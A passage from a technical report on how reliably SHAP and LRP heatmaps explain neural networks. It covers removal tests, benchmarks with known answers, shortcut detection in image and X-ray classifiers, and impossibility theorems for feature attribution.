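$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test should measure only $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the information about $C$ in the remaining pixels. The term $I(C;M)$ is the information about $C$ that the shape of the mask reveals. If every missing pixel has a colour that occurs nowhere else, the altered image reveals the mask completely, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the information leaked by the mask.

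Their alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the mask hard to recover by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours and adding some noise. Rong and colleagues found that rankings then depended much less on whether the test removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. They also found that skipping retraining reduced computation by up to 99% without significantly changing the results. ROAD can therefore test the original network, though the filled areas still don't look like real photographs.

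Neither ROAR nor ROAD deals with another effect of shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two random controls under ROAR on photographs of birds. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when half of the image was removed as scattered pixels, but 28% accurate when half was removed as a single random rectangle. Neither control uses the network to choose which pixels to remove, so the gap arises entirely because one large hole destroys more information than many tiny ones.

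Song and colleagues then blurred heatmaps from several methods without using the image or the network. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. A blurry map may therefore score better than a sharp one in these tests even if it is less informative. This could favor Grad-CAM's smoother maps over pixel-level SHAP and LRP maps, and it could make SHAP and LRP score differently if one of them produces smoother maps.

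### Realistic replacements

Picard and colleagues explain why filling the removed region with natural-looking content from a generative model often doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar images. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, but when the test removes it, the generative model fills the gap with more snow. The score stays high, so the faithful map fails the test. If the test removes the dog instead, the generative model may replace it with snow and add evidence for "husky". A realistic fill works only if the surroundings don't reveal the class, and whether they do is usually what the researcher is trying to find out.

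Simple fills have the opposite weakness. Picard and colleagues found that the fills that removed information best also produced the strangest images. Most of these fills were not neutral, because the network confidently predicted particular classes when the fill covered the whole picture. They instead search for an image that sets all the inputs to the network's last layer to zero, which offered a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image familiar. But the search may not find the best image, and each network needs its own, so a test of two networks uses a different replacement for each.

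Petsiuk and colleagues had already used different fills for different tests. They started insertion from a blurred image, because the network might classify a round patch on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often recover the detail in a small blurred area. Both choices are sensible, but the usual deletion and insertion scores therefore differ in fill as well as direction.

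### How far the metrics disagree

With so many choices, a researcher can probably find a removal test that favours either SHAP or LRP. Klein, Lüth and colleagues examined this problem in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) with a benchmark called LATEC. It applies 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to different networks and datasets, for 7,560 combinations. The data include photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe the surface of an object. Eleven of the metrics are meant to measure faithfulness, most by altering the input.

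The table gives the results for ordinary images, where rank 1 is best and rank 17 is worst.

| Method | Best and worst rank on the 11 faithfulness metrics | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP | 1 and 12 | 4.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1 and 11 | 5.7 |
| Input×Gradient | 3 and 15 | 7.1 |
| LRP | 1 and 16 | 12.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8 and 17 | 14.3 |

LRP came first on one metric and between 11th and 16th on the other ten. Klein and colleagues suggest that it concentrates on too few features and misses others that matter. But their LRP results combine the epsilon and gamma propagation rules, used for convolutional networks, with a rule that keeps only positive contributions, used for transformers, so the low ranks can't be attributed to any one rule. In particular, they are little evidence of how epsilon-LRP performs on a ReLU network, where it should perform much like Input×Gradient.

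The large gap between Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP means that a good result for one kind of SHAP doesn't show that another is good. In this benchmark, Kernel SHAP scored groups of pixels, and its results on images depended heavily on how the researchers grouped them. It did better on point clouds, which have fewer features, with an average rank of 7.0 out of 14.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed more than random rankings would. The metrics did so in a large majority of cases for Kernel SHAP, Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP, although they mostly ranked Kernel SHAP poorly. For Input×Gradient and DeepLIFT, agreement was significantly better than random in only about 27% of cases. An LRP variant for attention layers ranked first on three faithfulness metrics and last on another.

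The benchmark provides limited evidence about faithfulness for two reasons. The researchers tuned the explanation methods by looking at the maps, which may have favored maps that look plausible. Ranks also show only the order of the methods, so even the top-ranked method on a metric may not have beaten a random map by much.

*Finding the Right XAI Method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations of networks that predict the decade from a map of yearly temperature. It scores each explanation relative to one filled with uniform random numbers. LRP, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did well on faithfulness but worse on tests that randomise the network, while the reverse was true of the plain gradient and its smoothed versions. Which family of methods looks better therefore depends on which test is run.

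The metrics may also rank methods differently from one image to the next. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) investigated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods, and measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed between judges, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Suppose three methods rank 1, 2, 3 on one image and 1, 3, 2 on another. The squared differences between each method's two ranks are 0, 1 and 1, so their average, $D_o$, is 0.67. The average squared difference between all pairs of the six ranks, $D_e$, is 1.6, so alpha is 0.58.

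Tomsett and colleagues found that the metrics could be statistically unreliable, ranking explanation methods inconsistently across images. Even if SHAP scores clearly better than LRP on average over a thousand images, that average may be poor evidence that the SHAP map is better for a particular patient.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) treat some of this disagreement as unavoidable. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, they prove that three common criteria, infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the marked features are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those features remain.

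Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a model adds the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to half of $x_3$, and all three features equal 1, so the score is 1.5. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves a score of 1, while keeping only $x_3$ leaves 0.5, so $x_1$ is the better choice for sufficiency. But $x_3$ is the better choice for comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.5, while removing $x_1$ changes nothing, since $x_2$ still equals 1.

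Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers must justify a criterion by what the explanation is meant to show and how people will use it. For SHAP and LRP, researchers should use deletion to test a claim that the network depends on a region, and insertion to test a claim that the region is enough to produce the diagnosis.

A high score will mean less as researchers start to optimise maps for it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises maps directly for insertion to test whether a good score also reflects the hidden computation that produced it. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, and evaluates each map with two kinds of replacement because the result is sensitive to this choice. Subtracting the areas doesn't remove this sensitivity. Blücher and colleagues proposed a combined score for the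 same purpose in 2024, but Picard and colleagues tested more methods and replacements and found that its rankings could still change with the replacement used.

### A procedure for SHAP and LRP

The following procedure tests the original network. It costs far less than retraining and keeps the main sources of bias visible.

1. Fix the target score, the order and the stopping point in advance. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that some studies stop after 3.6% of the pixels and others after 30% or 50%, which can easily change the winner. Rank by signed attributions, so that the test removes evidence for the prediction first.
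2. Add up the attributions of both methods within the same patches, and remove whole patches. This prevents a smoother map from gaining an advantage through the shape of its holes.
3. Use at least two replacement methods, such as the average colour and the noisy interpolation from ROAD. Report the results separately, along with the network's output when the replacement covers the whole sample. If SHAP's baseline is the same as one of the replacements, say so.
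4. Remove patches in at least 20 random orders per sample. Also use the order given by an edge filter and the order given by another sample's map. A SHAP map that does no better than another patient's SHAP map has told the reader little about this patient.
5. Repeat the test with the lowest-ranked patches first. The score should hold up longer than in random order. If a map passes in one direction only, report both results.
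6. For each sample, report the map's AOPC minus the average for random order, and give the share of samples above zero. Summarise these differences over the dataset in the same way as agreement scores.
7. Test the patches where SHAP and LRP agree separately from those where they don't. If each method marks 100 patches and they share 60, then 40 are marked by SHAP alone and 40 by LRP alone. Remove each set of 40, a random 40 of the shared patches, and 40 that neither method marked, and compare the drops in score.

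Only step 7 tests whether agreement between SHAP and LRP helps to find the features that matter most to the network. Their overall curves may look alike simply because the two methods mark many of the same patches. If removing the shared patches lowers the score no more than removing those marked by SHAP alone, LRP's agreement has not helped to find those features.

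## Testing both methods where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph or a scan, so removal tests can't compare a heatmap with it. If researchers instead invent a task and write the function that produces its labels, they know how much each feature contributes and can check SHAP and LRP maps against those contributions.

### Building a task with a known answer

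The easiest functions to use are sums in which each term depends on one feature:

$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_d(x_d)$$

The contribution of feature $i$ is then $C_i(x_i) - C_i(b_i)$, where $b_i$ is its baseline value. For $F = 3x_1 - x_2^2$ at the sample (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, the correct attributions are 6 and −1. The features don't interact, so no joint effect has to be divided between them, but the attributions still depend on the baseline.

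The researcher trains a network on examples of $F$ and then explains the network, so the test assumes that the network learned $F$. High accuracy alone doesn't show this if some features are interchangeable, like the two blood markers that always had equal values. The assumption is safer if the features vary independently and the network is trained on a lot of data. Setting the weights by hand, as in the earlier two-input network, makes the assumption unnecessary, but few people need to explain a network like that. When a map doesn't match the known answer, either the explanation or the network could be wrong, as with the physical references for the Lorenz-63 system.

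### Circles and squares

The most useful benchmark for this report tests Deep SHAP and several LRP rules on the same network. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) generated 65-by-65-pixel images containing circular and square frames of random number, size and position. Frame pixels have the value 1 and all others 0. The network has to decide which shape covers more area. It trained on 450,000 images and classified slightly more than 99% of another 50,000 correctly. The researchers used so many images because comparing explanations with the known right answer is fair only if the network has learned the function almost perfectly.

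Relative to a blank image, each pixel of a square frame counts +1 towards "squares cover more", each pixel of a circular frame counts −1, and the rest count 0. For "circles cover more", the signs are reversed. The table shows how well each method's maps correlated with these correct values in the samples the researchers display.

| Method | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| LRP composite: LRP-0 in dense layers, alpha1-beta0 in convolutional layers | 0.8 to 0.9 |
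| The same composite, with a flat rule in the lowest layers | about 0.7 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| LRP-0, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| LRP alpha1-beta0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

These figures come from only a few samples, but Mamalakis and colleagues report the same order over many more. The composite rule was the most accurate, alpha1-beta0 was the least accurate, and the other methods fell in between.

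Deep SHAP and LRP-0 produced similar maps, but both were less accurate than the composite rule's map. A researcher who compared only Deep SHAP and LRP-0 would have found agreement and probably stopped there. Running all the methods and trusting the majority would have been no better, because LRP-0, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP would have outnumbered the most accurate method. LRP-0 and Input×Gradient are identical on this network, so they should count as one method.

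The arithmetic of correlation shows how little agreement guarantees. If two maps have correlations $a$ and $b$ with the truth, their correlation with each other must lie between

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

Two maps that each correlate with the truth at 0.55 can correlate with each other at anything from −0.40 to 1. If both correlate with the truth at 0.9, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. Accurate maps therefore have to agree, but agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Strong disagreement is more informative. If SHAP and LRP correlate at 0.2, at least one of them correlates with the truth at no more than 0.77. This holds only if both methods have the same right answer, so it doesn't apply when they use different baselines.

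Alpha1-beta0 scores only 0.1 to 0.2, mostly because it gave every frame the same sign. A map that found every frame pixel exactly but coloured them all red would score about the same. In one of the displayed images, where squares cover 270 pixels and circles 180, its correlation with the truth would be 0.19. In the other, with 255 square pixels and 342 circle pixels, it would be 0.14.

Even in this test, the ground truth is debatable. It gives each pixel of a frame equal credit, although, as Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge, a pixel counts as part of a square only because of its neighbours. The function does not define a value for a square with half its pixels missing, but exact Shapley values would depend on such incomplete shapes. A network could also judge a frame's size from its edges and still be right 99% of the time. Deep SHAP is at a further disadvantage because it uses training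 images as its background, while the ground truth assumes a blank one. I would trust the benchmark on the signs and the large gaps, but would not read much into a difference of 0.1.

### The same network with shifted inputs

Mamalakis and colleagues then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the frames had the value 0 and the background −1. They adjusted the biases in the network's first layer so that every prediction stayed the same.

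For example, suppose a single neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for a pixel with the value 1. After the shift, it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ for a pixel with the value 0. The output is 1 in both cases, but LRP-0 gives the pixel a relevance of 1 before the shift and 0 afterwards, because all the relevance now goes to the bias.

On the full network, Deep SHAP's map stayed the same because its background images shifted along with the sample. The map from the composite with the flat rule also stayed the same, because that rule ignores pixel values. The maps from all the other LRP rules changed. So did the map from Integrated Gradients, whose baseline the researchers left at zero; moving it to −1 would have restored the original map. Most of the changed maps marked the outlines of the frames but not their interiors. Training a new network on the shifted images gave very similar results,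 so the adjusted biases did not cause the changes.

The shift made Deep SHAP and LRP-0 disagree without changing any predictions. The composite rule that had been the most accurate also became inaccurate, so a benchmark score for an LRP rule holds only for inputs where zero means that a feature is absent.

The grouping of methods didn't hold on a real problem either. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a deeper network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, in simulated weather maps. LRP-0 gave maps too noisy to read, while Deep SHAP and the composite rule highlighted the same wind patterns near expert-labelled rivers. Nobody knows the correct attributions for this network, and it classified only 62% of the test data correctly. The researchers think the maps may add to the network's trustworthiness, and they recommend reading several methods together with each one's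 known faults in mind. This is better than counting how many methods agree, but on the frames it works only for someone who already knows which fault to look for.

### Questions about objects in a scene

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests explanations on rendered scenes with three to ten coloured shapes. The network receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object matters to each simple question, so a correct explanation should highlight that object. The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve several objects. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and the researchers scored explanations only for correct answers.

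Their first measure is the share of relevance inside the target object:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

The second, rank accuracy, takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object has and counts the share that lie on it.

| Method | Mass on the target | Rank accuracy on the target | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP: alpha1-beta0, with a special rule for the input layer | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
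| LRP: alpha1-beta0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The study did not test SHAP by name, but it tested Integrated Gradients, which is Gradient SHAP with one fixed baseline. Integrated Gradients and LRP differ in which object they mark, but they are level in the last column, so a reader who checked only whether the maps fell on objects would call them equally good.

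Alpha1-beta0 scores best here after scoring worst on the frames because the two benchmarks measure different things. Arras and colleagues converted every heatmap to positive values before scoring it, so the signs could not lower any method's score. On these results, alpha1-beta0 might be a reasonable choice for locating evidence, but it is unsuitable for distinguishing evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

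The choice of settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline and 0.27 with black. Epsilon-LRP also did very poorly when used in all layers. A zero (black) baseline and the epsilon rule bring SHAP and LRP closest together algebraically, but both were poor choices on this network. Someone who used them to make the comparison fair could have found that the two methods' maps agreed well even though both maps were poor.

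The scores are probably optimistic for every method. Arras and colleagues used the benchmark itself to choose each method's variant and the best of ten ways to combine the colour channels. They note that a user without a known answer couldn't do this. The scores also rose when the network was more certain. The share of LRP's relevance that fell on the target went from 0.85 to 0.90 for the most confident answers. Some of the missing relevance may therefore reflect the network's uncertainty between objects.

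To check that the network used the target, the researchers repeated the test using only questions about colour, which can't be answered from any other part of the image. The scores of the three best methods rose by at most 0.02. Shadows remain a small gap in the argument, since they could reveal an object's shape but lie outside its mask.

Arras and colleagues present their results as evidence against the weight-randomisation tests, which Guided Backpropagation and alpha1-beta0 tend to fail. I don't think the two conflict, because a rule could do well on one test and fail the other. Changing the question changes the values of the hidden neurons, so a map that follows those values will move to another object. The benchmark only includes maps for the answer the network gave, not for a rival answer with the same image and question. Sixt and colleagues did compare maps for rival answers, and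 found that those from alpha1-beta0 did not distinguish a cat from a spaniel.

### The subject of a verb

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is "are" because its subject, "keys", is plural. Arras and colleagues used this rule in their 2025 comparison of methods for transformers to determine which word an explanation should mark. They explained the difference between a language model's scores for the singular and plural verb, then checked whether the resulting map marked the subject. Their dataset has about 29,000 real sentences, and they used automatic parsing software to locate the subjects.

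The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which at least one of the two highest-ranked tokens (words or parts of words) belonged to the subject. ALTI-Logit is another method that divides the score among the tokens. The version labelled "LRP" treats attention weights as constants, while AttnLRP passes relevance through them.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
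|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

AttnLRP does better than LRP on BERT and LLaMA-3 but worse on GPT-2. The researchers can't yet explain the difference, since the models are built from similar parts. An LRP rule's results on one family of models don't seem to reliably predict its results on another, even when the task is the same. Input×Gradient and LRP are nearly identical on ReLU networks, but not on GPT-2, where Input×Gradient is close to random and both versions of LRP do well. The study didn't include SHAP, and I know of no reason to expect SHAP to agree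 with either version of LRP on these models.

The right answer is also less certain here than for the frames, because researchers chose the function that labelled the frames, whereas these language models learned from ordinary text and may use other clues, such as "these" before a noun. Even AttnLRP, on the smaller LLaMA-3 model, placed only 39% of its positive relevance on the subject, against 13% for random attributions. The rest may be error, or it may fall on words the model really used. In a test that assumed every other word should get zero or negative relevance, Input×Gradient scored near random and the other methods mostly scored worse. The researchers concluded that the assumption was wrong.

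An earlier version of the benchmark, by other researchers, mistakenly took the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to a later one. With the answers corrected and the method unchanged, ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure based on how high the method ranks the subject.

### Shortcuts that researchers found with LRP

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Researchers often call a model that relies on one a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Shortcuts provide a partial known answer because researchers can remove the suspected feature and check whether the prediction changes, even though the full attribution is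 unknown.

In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. LRP maps of the deep neural network marked the horse and rider. Maps of the other classifier, an older design based on Fisher vectors, mostly marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

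People sometimes credit this discovery to clustering, but single heatmaps had already shown it. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced clustering to avoid having to look through thousands of maps. Their procedure, Spectral Relevance Analysis, works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP map for every sample of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, which treats maps as points in a network and looks for sets that are closely connected to each other but not to the rest.
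4. Use the gaps between successive eigenvalues, numbers that the clustering produces, to judge how many distinct groups there are.
5. Look at a few maps from each group.

For the older classifier's horses, this produced four groups: horse with rider, tag in upright photographs, tag in wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment. More importantly, the deep network's aeroplane maps fell into clearly separate groups, and in one of them the relevance lay on the image border. The software had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Nobody had noticed the relevance on the border when inspecting the maps by hand. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used the padding.

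Clustering helps most with rare shortcuts. If only one photograph in a hundred has a tag, a random sample of twenty heatmaps has an 82% chance of including no tagged photographs. Using recurrence across samples in this way is legitimate because a recurring pattern is a reason to investigate the model, not proof that it is sound. Clustering can't show whether a group of heatmaps reflects a fault, so someone still has to look at the maps and test for any fault they suspect.

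A deep network can learn the tag too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that the tag had high relevance for "horse" in a VGG-16 network trained on the same photographs. The paper used a version of LRP that produces a range of maps for each image, and the tag stood out even in the fifth-percentile map, which should highlight only features with consistently high relevance. Given the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, though, I would give more weight to the results of cutting and pasting the tag than to any map that marks it.

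### Shortcuts in models that others build on

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in models trained without labels, which many other systems build on. In one case, they combined 2,597 chest X-rays from an older American collection with 535 from a COVID-19 collection, passed them through a pretrained model called PubMedCLIP, and trained a classifier on its output to detect COVID-19.

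The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every scan in the older collection correctly, but its accuracy was only 75.2% on the COVID-19 collection, where it misclassified 40% of the scans without the disease as positive. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that shows which pairs of features make a model treat two images as similar. PubMedCLIP represented two scans of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had text printed on them. The separate accuracy figures had already revealed the problem, but calculating them required knowing which collection each scan came from, whereas using BiLRP did not.

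Kauffmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy models lost on photographs by relying on the wrong features. CLIP, a general image model, relied on a logo in the corner of garbage-truck pictures. When they inserted a logo into every truck picture, so that it no longer distinguished one kind of truck from another, CLIP's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the truck itself, but in pictures of fish, they responded to the people holding the fish. On a balanced set of pictures that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and BarlowTwins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

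An ordinary heatmap would largely have missed the problem in their most instructive case, a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compared each product image with images of faultless products. Its LRP maps mostly marked the actual defect, with some relevance scattered over the background, and most readers would have accepted them. The researchers then added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back without changing the prediction, so that LRP could also assign relevance to coarse and fine patterns. The scattered relevance came mainly from very fine patterns unrelated to defects. When they resized the images with a better method, which smooths such patterns away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

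*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) earlier compared heatmaps of such detectors with hand-drawn outlines of the defects. Every model it studied used irrelevant features in at least some cases, each in a different way, so finding one model's shortcut doesn't help predict another's.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All of these examples are successes, which are what researchers tend to publish. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts so that they could also count failures. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each training set, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to one class.

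They then tested whether the network relied on the planted feature by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the planted class. They counted a network as relying on the feature if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every planted feature. Many studies with known answers assume this reliance without testing it.

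The next table shows how closely the maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, measured by SSIM. The first number in each cell is for a network that relied on the tag, and the second is for a normal network.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
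| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps marked the tag about equally well whether or not the network relied on it. On the hand X-rays, the difference was large enough to be useful, but only to someone who has a normal network to compare with. The study did not test SHAP or LRP. The method it tested that is most similar to SHAP is Integrated Gradients, and the watermark experiment found the same false alarms with Gradient SHAP and two LRP rules, so I see no reason to expect SHAP or LRP to do better.

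All four methods struggled with the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without the planted feature, to imitate a user who doesn't know what to look for. In the tag experiments, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the shortcut, but values around 0.3 mean weak similarity on their own scale, so the maps did differ. A user with only one network can't see that difference and wouldn't know what it meant. Comparing pairs of normal networks would show how much of the difference comes from retraining alone.

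Their study of 200 people is clearer evidence. Participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The maps made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user defines in advance.

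*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes a more positive view, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Both views could be right, because a computer comparing many maps can extract information about a shortcut that a person looking at a few of them may miss.

### Why some shortcuts show up

The source tag and the padding had a fixed place in the image, so a heatmap could highlight them. A blur or a very fine texture covers the same pixels as the object, so a pixel heatmap can't separate it from the object. Kauffmann and colleagues succeeded with fine patterns because they changed the features being explained, and a SHAP user could do the same by using frequency bands as the features instead of pixels.

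The samples also have to contain the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining images that include the suspected feature, for the class it is supposed to indicate, but only someone who already suspects the feature can do this. Lapuschkin and colleagues didn't need to suspect the padding beforehand because they clustered the heatmaps of a whole class, which was bound to include the affected images. In the cases that convince me most, the researchers followed up the heatmap by moving the tag, changing the padding or resizing the images differently, and the output changed.

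Agreement between SHAP and LRP provides none of this. Both would mark the dog when the network relies on a blur behind it. A more useful way to combine them is to cluster the SHAP maps and the LRP maps separately and check whether the same samples end up together. A group that appears with both methods is a good candidate for an experiment on the input. A group that appears with only one is still worth examining, since the frames showed that a method that disagrees with the rest can be the accurate one.

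Researchers who plan to rely on such maps can also run the planted test on their own data. They train at least two networks of the intended design, one with a tag on a single class and one with the tag spread evenly over all classes. After confirming with the switching test that only the first network relies on the tag, they apply SHAP and LRP to both networks' predictions on the same tagged images and record the share of each method's relevance that falls on the tag. If SHAP puts 40% there for the first network and 35% for the second, a SHAP map that marks a real hospital tag is weak evidence that the model uses it. If LRP's shares are also this close, an LRP map that marks the tag adds no evidence.

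## What agreement can support in a claim of transparency

Someone who sees a heatmap that marks a hospital tag may conclude that the network would respond differently if the tag changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users can't draw this kind of conclusion from SHAP values more reliably than by guessing, unless they know more about the model.

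### Different models with the same SHAP value

The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature changes near its current value. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline prediction. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of terms that each use one feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

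The setting must also meet two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously over a range around its current value, with some baseline data outside that range. The possible models must be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a piecewise-linear function outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

Suppose someone uses a feature's attribution to decide whether the output is rising or falling. Call the worst-case probability of recognising a rising model the sensitivity, and that of recognising a falling one the specificity. Under the conditions above,

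$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A perfect rule would score 1 on both. A coin toss ignores the attribution, scores 0.5 on both, and already reaches the limit.

An example with one feature shows why. The three models below all return 1 at $x = 2$ and 0 at a baseline of zero, so any complete method must give $x$ an attribution of 1.

| Model | Output just above $x = 2$ | SHAP and Integrated Gradients | LRP-0 |
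|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | Rises | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | Stays the same | 1 | 0 |
| $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | Falls | 1 | −2 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly on all three models, but neither method distinguishes one model from another. LRP-0 does, because on ReLU networks it equals Input×Gradient and so depends on the slope at the sample. The theorem doesn't apply to LRP-0 here, because the biases absorb part of the score and the method is therefore not complete. But the slope is reliable only for small changes. In the second model, LRP-0 gives $x$ no relevance at $x = 2$, although lowering $x$ to 0.5 halves the output.

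The theorem describes the worst case, which may not be typical of trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained 20 test samples per network. They used the explanations to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result matters less than it might seem to, because the features were single pixels and few people use a heatmap to predict the effect of changing one pixel.

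The theorem limits what anyone can infer about a model from one method's attributions. Sarpong and Commey conclude from it that attribution methods must disagree, but the theorem doesn't show this, and the two complete methods in the table agree every time.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing a model's sensitivity to a feature directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the output. If the output can't change faster than the features do, about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to test whether it moves by more than 1% when ten features change by up to 5%. This test would detect over 90% of sensitive models and never flag an insensitive one. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method works for a small watermark but not for every pixel of a scan.

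Correlated features cause a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. In the earlier blood-marker example, a faithful ranking must change between the two models, so it cannot be stable. Declaring a tie avoids this conflict, but the ranking is then incomplete because it no longer orders every pair of features.

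### When exact Shapley values favour an irrelevant feature

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their collaborators object to the way SHAP defines importance. Their smallest example appears in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026). The model has two features, each 0 or 1:

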